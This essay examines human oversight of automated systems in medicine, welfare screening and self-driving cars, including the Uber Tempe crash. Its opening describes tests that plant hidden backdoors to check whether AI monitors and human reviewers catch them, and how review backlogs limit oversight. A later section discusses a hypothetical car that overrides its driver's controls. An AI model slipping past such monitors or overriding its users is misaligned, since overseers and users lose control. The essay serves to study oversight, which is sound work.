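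The most direct test is to **plant errors** and count how many the reviewer catches. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American regulators already do this in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do the same with, for example, a code change that contains a hidden backdoor. Apollo Research has run tests like this on the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. As of November 2026, nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

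Suppose a bank plants 50 wrongful refusals among a clerk's ordinary cases and the clerk catches 20. The catch rate *p* is 20/50, or 40%. With so few planted errors (*n* = 50), luck has a large influence, so the result needs a margin of error. A standard formula for proportions, the Wilson interval, uses *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.438 ± 0.141) / 1.077

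The interval runs from about 28% to 54%. The clerk's long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere in that range, so a colleague who catches 25 of the 50 may be no better. If the clerk had caught 80 out of 200, the catch rate would still be 40%, but the interval would shrink to about 33% to 47%.

A clerk who rejected every output would catch all 50 errors. The bank therefore also has to count the correct outputs the clerk overturns. Whether the clerk improves the bank's decisions overall depends on both figures and on how often the software is wrong.

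### What planted errors can miss

People behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think tests with planted errors plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. The EDPS recommends planting threats at airports partly because this keeps screeners alert when real threats are very rare. How accurate the result is therefore depends on how the organisation uses the test. If a bank plants errors all year, the clerk's extra alertness is a permanent part of the job, and the measured rate may be about right, whereas an announced test week every January measures only how well the clerk works that week.

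Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools rather than people, but the method is the same. The best tool caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every tool missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test that includes only conspicuous mistakes will therefore overstate how well a reviewer catches errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and it is unknown whether real papers contain a similar mix of errors.

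Records of real defects avoid the problem of artificial ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log whether a person reviewed each AI-generated output, and whether each defect came to light during the review, after the review but before the company used the output, or later. But such a log includes only the defects that somebody eventually finds, so if everyone misses the same kind of error, review will look more effective than it is.

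It is hard to plant an error in a decision that has no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. A tester can plant a miscalculated income in a loan file, but would find it much harder to plant an indisputably unfair choice between two good job candidates. Testing also takes money and expertise, and Langer and colleagues see no settled answer to how often an organisation should repeat it, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

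### One reviewer or the whole organisation?

Most of what a reviewer needs comes from other people. Managers set the caseload and targets, developers decide what appears on the screen, and someone else usually decides whether an override counts. Crick treats control as a property of the whole system of people and technology, not of an override button. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also want the law to regulate the whole arrangement instead of just adding a person to it.

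Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that a person's ability to oversee a system depends on relationships with other people, because professionals develop their expertise through dealings with colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect. A doctor who used to ask a colleague about a puzzling scan may stop once a program supplies a confident score, and both doctors then lose a chance to learn. Banks also wants professionals to work with developers on a system's data and design, since reviewers alone have repeatedly failed to prevent bias. The essay draws on earlier research into expertise and does not test whether closer relationships lead reviewers to catch more errors.

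If control belongs to everybody, nobody could end up answering for the result. The tracing condition still requires at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Banks's view can be compatible with this, because one person can be responsible for a decision while others are responsible for giving that person the time, information and authority to make it well.

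Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, by contrast, assumes that individual overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The proposed safeguards include rotating overseers, having several people decide together, and publishing the results of overseers' performance tests. A second reviewer adds more when the two reviewers miss different errors. If each catches 40% of errors independently, together they catch 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), but if they always miss the same ones, they still catch only 40%. Litvak's AI tools fell between these two cases, together catching 93 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best tool alone.

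An organisation can also test the process as a whole. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They also consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week, roughly the number Anthropic has reported. At that pace, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. Staff could perhaps work faster in an emergency, but even a reviewer who catches every error could do little about a case they reach eighteen months late.

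## How often human reviewers catch machine errors

A reviewer with the power, time and authority to correct a machine may still miss most of its mistakes. People follow the machine's answer against the evidence, stop paying attention when errors are rare, and lose the skill needed to spot them. How often reviewers miss errors varies a great deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), radiologists adopted wrong AI diagnoses between 25% and 80% of the time, depending largely on the format of the advice. By contrast, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania made sound decisions in many cases where faulty software showed them the wrong score.

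### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, but they then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. This means an operator who was supposedly not good enough to do the job has to judge whether the machine is doing it properly.

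Bainbridge saw two problems with this. Even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who takes over in an emergency has to handle an unusual situation while out of practice with routine ones. Both problems get worse as the machine improves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

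Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses one loan in every 200 refusals, and a clerk reviews 40 refusals a day. The clerk sees about one error a week. If the bank improves the software until it makes one error in 2,000, the clerk sees about one every ten weeks. This is better for customers, because far fewer are wrongly refused. But the clerk now goes about ten weeks between errors, finding that the software was right every time, and so has more reason to think that checking is a waste of time when the next error arrives.

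### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A loan clerk commits an error of commission by signing a refusal that the software proposed, although the file contains proof of a good salary. The clerk commits an error of omission by approving a loan on a forged payslip because the software raised no alarm. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people relied too much on automation more often when tasks were complex or time was short, and less often when they had to answer to others for their decisions.

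Anchoring has a similar effect but does not require any trust in the machine. People who see a number before estimating tend to stay too close to it, even if they know they should adjust.

Either effect could explain the results of an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

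| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right, but it more than doubled the radiologists' success rate when the suggestions were wrong. Even so, the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The researchers simulated the AI and gave it a high error rate, so the percentages do not apply directly to a working clinic.

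Doctors may also defer to a machine when consulting it is optional. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference works. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

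Doctors with the unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap understates the harm from the errors because the score covers all six cases and only three were altered. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points.

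### Failing to notice that the system has broken down

People can reject many of a machine's wrong answers without realising that the machine itself has failed. In the randomised trial *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, and finally to 0%, according to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026). The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

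That final 58% is better than it looks, because the AI was always wrong and the physicians had to depart from its advice to get any case right. But they still got about two cases in five wrong, although the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in this part of the trial. Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

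This matters most for a person on the loop, whose job is to halt a failing system. A doctor who corrects one patient's diagnosis but doesn't suspect the software will leave it running for the next patient. The trial has clear limits. It tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most software does in practice. A gradual decline could well be harder to notice.

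Feedback on the results does not necessarily help reviewers catch machine errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as much less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor found out whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

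The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. They were therefore almost exactly right about the patients the AI had marked as poor candidates, but overestimated the drug's effectiveness for the "highly sensitive" patients.

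Their own decisions may have hidden the mistake from them. If a wrong classification leads a doctor to treat 89% of 30 patients, only about three go untreated, which is far too few to show how many would have recovered anyway.

In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. The AI does not explain all of this error, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover on their own. But only the labels can explain the 20-point gap, because the two groups were identical.

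The study can't establish whether the doctors deferred to the labels because an AI had supplied them, since it had no comparison group that saw the same labels from a human colleague or saw no labels. The doctors also had no medical histories or test results. Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to real clinics, where doctors know much more about each patient.

### Losing the skill

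Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine takes it over. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, gives the example of a radiologist who becomes less confident or proficient in reading scans without AI. Such a radiologist would also be worse at judging whether the AI had read a scan correctly.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that helps doctors detect adenomas, and then used it in some examinations but not others. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who looked only at the examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the software arrived,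 and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

Zhou mentions a possible mechanism, a habit of searching less that might persist when detection software is off. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved less when such software was running.

The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who had an examination without AI were chosen at random, and that the patients before and after differed. The later group had more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, and this makes the fall harder to explain by differences between the patients. But the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per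 examination hardly changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after the software period differed significantly from its results before.

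The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not refute the Polish one. The margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish doctors were using it for other patients during the same months. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the software is gone. If so, doctors at a hospital that uses the software every day would still be at their weakest when it failed.

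### Reviewers who did catch errors

Screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about suspected abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored the risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. It later emerged that the software had been reading some entries in families' records as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the screeners should have seen and compared them with the scores shown.

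The screeners treated cases with the same displayed score differently, which they would not have done if they had blindly followed the software. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score the fault had lowered and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those with falsely low scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range. So the screeners seem to have picked out families who needed help.

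Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. For the highest scores, a screener needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. Screeners investigated 66% of these cases overall, and 57% of those that scored this high only because of the fault. Among lower scores, they showed little sign of noticing inflated ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Reviewers may therefore be better at catching errors in one direction than in the other.

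The screeners had several advantages. They had heard the call, which the score did not take into account. They had the access and the time to check the county's records, where the entries that the software read as zero were still correct. They had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. They could also disagree with it, though sometimes only with a supervisor's consent.

Access to the evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions could see the mammograms. Evidence that the machine has not already interpreted may matter more. A screener who remembers an alarming call and then sees a low score has a reason to look again. The doctors in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues had only a label and a series of outcomes.

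The lack of an explanation may also have helped, because the software displayed only a number and screeners who wanted to understand a case had to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the software's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have convinced screeners that they didn't need to check.

Unlike a laboratory experiment, this evidence comes from real decisions with serious consequences. But the fault was unplanned and studied only afterwards, so the evidence cannot show which advantage mattered most. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The "right" score was only what the software would have calculated from correct data, and it may have been a poor guide to the danger a child was in. It is also unknown whether screeners who joined after 2016, and never did the job without a score, would perform as well.

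### Do the remedies work?

Reviewers could commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's, which might otherwise distort their judgment. Sterz and colleagues recommend this, and the heart-sound trial tested it. The group that judged first did not perform better overall. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, that group scored 52%, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The trial had only 48 physicians, so chance may account for some of that gap.

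Reviewers who judge first could also benefit less from the machine's advice when it is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The method may still be worth using as an audit test, even if it does not make reviewers more accurate.

**Explanations.** A reviewer who can see the machine's reasoning might find the flaw in it. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in.

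| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, at 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them recognise and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading them to accept correct answers, and the AI was also right slightly more often in that format.

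The ranked list did the most harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But the figures are based on very few errors. Out of 20 cases, GPT-4 got five wrong with little explanation, four with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the list. GPT-4 is also an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if Bainbridge was right, reviewers may be less prepared for those that remain.

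Explanations are riskier for people who cannot judge them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which almost 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions. A persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People with clinical training showed the same effect, but it was much weaker.

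All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, but the planted errors still misled them. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. There is better evidence that skill at the task itself helps. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the least experienced, and the Allegheny screeners had practised without the software. If this skill is what protects reviewers, organisations need to let people keep doing some of the work unaided, which loses some of the time automation was meant to save.

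The most promising result so far comes from attaching a warning to each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained doctors, who were given six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the benchmark accuracy and the individual ratings, we can't tell which helped.

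The ratings were an average from three other language models, so machines were doing part of the doctors' checking. The researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, and the models may find those easier to spot than errors they would have made themselves. If all of them miss the same error, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and has even less reason to question it.

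## Human control of automated vehicles

The driver of an automated car may have two or three seconds to notice and correct a mistake, whereas a doctor who doubts a computer's reading of a scan can usually look at the scan again. Whether those seconds are enough depends partly on the driver and partly on decisions that engineers, managers and lawmakers made long before the journey.

### Three ways to share the driving

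SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4 each divide control between people and software differently.

**Constant supervision (Level 2).** The car steers and manages its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without being prompted. The driver is still legally driving, although the software makes most of the moment-to-moment decisions and the driver's control consists of noticing bad ones in time to correct them.

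At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals that they must take over. Until then, control lies with the software and the people who designed it. The driver's control depends on whether the software detects its own limits early enough.

A Level 4 car drives itself within a limited area, and nobody on board has to take over. Remote staff help when the software cannot resolve a situation. Most of the control lies with the people who designed the car and decided where it may run.

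A driver supervising an automated car may not feel in control, even with both hands on the wheel. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports an experiment in which 24 drivers supervised a simulated car that steered itself past slower traffic and, on every automated run, headed for a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and the software steered together. In the other, the software stopped steering when the driver applied enough force to the wheel, and gradually resumed after the driver had eased off for a second. The more the driver's steering conflicted with the software's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them, and drivers felt less in control when the wheel resisted them. The researchers treat the results as preliminary because the participants were young, came from around one university and knew that the automation might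 fail.

### A takeover, second by second

A planned takeover starts with an alert, such as a chime. The driver has to look up, work out what is happening on the road, and then steer or brake. If the automation fails without an alert, the driver first has to notice the problem.

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeovers and found an average time of 2.7 seconds. Many of these experiments confronted drivers with an emergency. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let drivers take over at their own pace. The median was 4.6 seconds for those who had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been doing something else. The slowest needed about 26 seconds.

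The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two response times from a real road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, was studying a crash involving an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Earlier in the drive, an alert sounded because the automation was switching off, and the operator took control three seconds later. About 19 minutes after that, with the automation back on, the car hit a pedestrian, and no alert sounded until a fifth of a second before impact. The operator happened to look up about one second before the impact and began to steer just before it, so she took about a second to go from seeing the road to moving the wheel.

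At 70 mph (113 km/h), the British motorway limit, a car covers 31 metres every second.

| Interval | Seconds | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up to first steering movement, Tempe | about 1 | 31 m |
| Average takeover across 129 studies | 2.7 | 85 m |
| Alert to manual control, Tempe | 3 | 94 m |
| Unhurried takeover, driver watching the road | 4.6 | 144 m |
| Unhurried takeover, driver busy with something else | 6.1 | 191 m |

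Braking adds to this distance. Police found that the car could slow at 0.92 *g*, or about 9 m/s², on the dry road in Tempe. At that rate, the stopping distance from 70 mph, *v*²/2*a*, is about 54 metres, so a driver who responds in 2.7 seconds comes to rest roughly 140 metres after the alert.

Drivers may also take the wheel before they can steer well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. United Nations rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems normally give the driver at least ten seconds, or 313 metres at 70 mph, to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. That is generous compared with average takeover times, but it only helps with dangers the software can identify ten seconds ahead.

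### The Tempe crash

Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. The Uber car, a modified Volvo, approached at about 44 mph with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and the automation and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

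| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
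| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

Uber's automated car had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but three design choices wasted most of it. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating a person crossing the road as a new object. It also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Finally, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies during that second, but the car did not signal that the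 delay had begun. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent a collision altogether.

Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

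Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Investigators judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and avoid the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It further cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber's cars had carried two staff until autumn 2017, when the company merged the two jobs, partly to put more cars on the road. Supervisors could check recordings from the inward-facing cameras but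 seldom did. These checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the ten months or so before the crash, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

The NTSB does not decide legal liability. Prosecutors treated the operator and the company differently. In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). According to Meyer (2019), the company had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

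The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The timings weaken this defence, because a driver who was watching would have had more than an instant. Vasquez had the power to prevent the death. But Uber had made one person's attention the main safeguard against software it expected to make mistakes, in a job where attention predictably fades. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. An organisation that relies on vigilance in those conditions has to check that its operators are paying attention.

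### Ranking the reasons a car should follow

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) tried to make the Delft theory's tracking condition usable for car designers by ranking human reasons according to how closely they bear on what the car does.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio started from John Michon's standard model in traffic psychology, which divides driving into three tasks. Operational control is steering and braking, tactical control is manoeuvring, such as overtaking, and strategic control is planning the trip. They added social norms and values beyond the driver's own plans. An intention to steer right is *proximal*, or very close to the car's behaviour. The plan to get home safely is more distant, or *distal*, and the reasons behind laws requiring safe driving are more distant still. As the reasons become more distant, the people who hold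 them also change, from the driver to designers, governments and society.

The same movement of the car can serve several reasons at once. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, so that they can get home and sleep before work. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, gives the tactical example of a driver who wants to change lanes smoothly. The car tracks that reason only if it changes lanes in a way the driver would consider smooth.

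Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry. The car tracked the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he had left the driving to the car, and it failed to track his more distant reason, which was to arrive alive. It did not detect the lorry, and it had not slowed down and stopped earlier, when he did not respond to its warnings.

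They then sketch two rules for a future car:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

In their first imagined case, Lucy insists on driving herself home through fog. The car lets her drive until they approach a wreck she cannot see. It then swerves around the wreck, because her wish to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. In the second case, John sees the same wreck and tries to drive past it. The car disables his steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls for help and tells him to assist, because a legal duty to rescue outranks his plan to go home.

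Lucy would presumably welcome what the car does. John's case is more troubling, since the car is under human control only in the sense that it obeys lawmakers instead of him. A reason's distance from the action is also a poor guide to its importance. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a child breaks a traffic rule for the sake of what the rule protects, so the car would need a way to determine which rules can be overridden. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present their rules as one possible policy, which favours safety over individual freedom, and accept that reasonable people may choose another.

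Engineers have begun to build such rankings into software. *CARE Drive* (2026) describes systems that list the relevant people and their reasons, then choose the path that best reflects those reasons. It also proposes a way to test whether vision-language driving models respond to human reasons.

### Why a designer may have more control than a driver

A driver with hands on the wheel can change where the car goes next, but the designer decides what the sensors can recognise, how fast the car may travel, what it does when uncertain and how much warning it gives. If the driver gets one second of warning, their control is limited to what a person can do in that second.

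Uber's changes to its software after the Tempe crash show how much the designers had controlled. Engineers made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. The engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so the simulation is little evidence of how the software would handle other dangers. These changes would nevertheless affect every car in the fleet on every journey, whereas an operator in the driver's seat can affect only one car. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives the simpler example of an update that makes cars drive more slowly and keep a greater distance from others.

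Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control. A driverless car that reliably follows its passengers' plans and society's rules may be under better control than a partly automated car whose driver has stopped paying attention.

Designers, however, have to exercise their control in advance. They cannot respond to a danger they failed to foresee, and one mistake affects the whole fleet. A responsibility gap can also arise if the terms of use place all responsibility on a driver who overestimates what the car can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want evidence that drivers are able and motivated to do what a design requires of them, and new forms of training and licensing where they are not.

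### Nine principles for design

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, drew nine principles from earlier work on weapons, driving and healthcare. They apply to any autonomous system, but cars illustrate them well:

- Distinguish people close to the car's operation, such as drivers, from more distant ones, such as designers and regulators.
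- Meet the tracing condition.
- Meet the tracking condition, and let people contest the system's performance.
- Treat the vehicle, its users, the road and the institutions around them as one system.
- Use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate those already in use.
- Keep improving control, through changes by designers and regulators and through learning by drivers and software.
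- Involve a broad range of people with relevant interests and knowledge.
- Make the division of work between person and machine explicit.
- Build in redundancy, so that one failure does not lead to disaster.

Calvert notes that the existing theory did not include redundancy. The Uber crash in Tempe strongly supports adding it, because Uber had removed a second staff member and a second braking system, and the remaining person and software then failed at the same time.

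In the principle about learning, Calvert expects experience to improve a driver's control. Experience probably does improve how drivers handle the system, but it can also make them less watchful. The principles come from a synthesis of the literature rather than a trial, and they do not specify how much redundancy or driver attention is enough.

### Moving responsibility from driver to company

If designers hold most of the control, it seems unfair to prosecute the person in the driver's seat for how the car drives. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a way to shift that responsibility. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel legally, and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. Once a vehicle is authorised, a company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, answers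 for how it drives.

The "user-in-charge" is a person in the vehicle who could take over driving. While the authorised system is driving, this person cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding. They keep other duties, such as having insurance. If the system needs them to take over, it must give them enough time to prepare. It must also drive safely in the meantime and deal safely with a failure to respond. The person's immunity ends when that time runs out. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems.

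Regulators can fine the company, order changes or suspend its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information, but it does not simply take on the driver's criminal liability. Victims can claim from the vehicle's insurer under an earlier law without first proving which engineer made a mistake.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because Uber employed her to monitor the car and intervene, and so the car would not have been travelling autonomously under the Act's definition. Drivers of Level 2 cars remain responsible for the same reason. The Act makes an organisation answerable, but the tracing condition requires one suitable person, and the Act does not guarantee that there is one. A company could hold an authorisation while its engineers and managers each assume that somebody else is that person.

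The Act is not yet fully in force. In 2025 the government said it aimed to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to complete the new system in the second half of 2027.

### Help from a distance

Staff outside a driverless car can have very different amounts of control over it. A remote driver steers and brakes over a data link. A remote assistant only supplies information or suggests a route while the car's software keeps driving. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists typical early requirements for remote operators: a driving licence, a two-way communication link and information for monitoring the car.

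Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, relies on remote assistants. Its chief safety officer told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that they give guidance and do not drive the cars. A car might request guidance when it cannot determine whether a lane is closed, and its software can reject the answer. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey later that month that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

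That ratio works if few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dark traffic lights and requested confirmation at the same time. The requests formed a queue, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Even a competent assistant's control over any one car depended on how many others were waiting.

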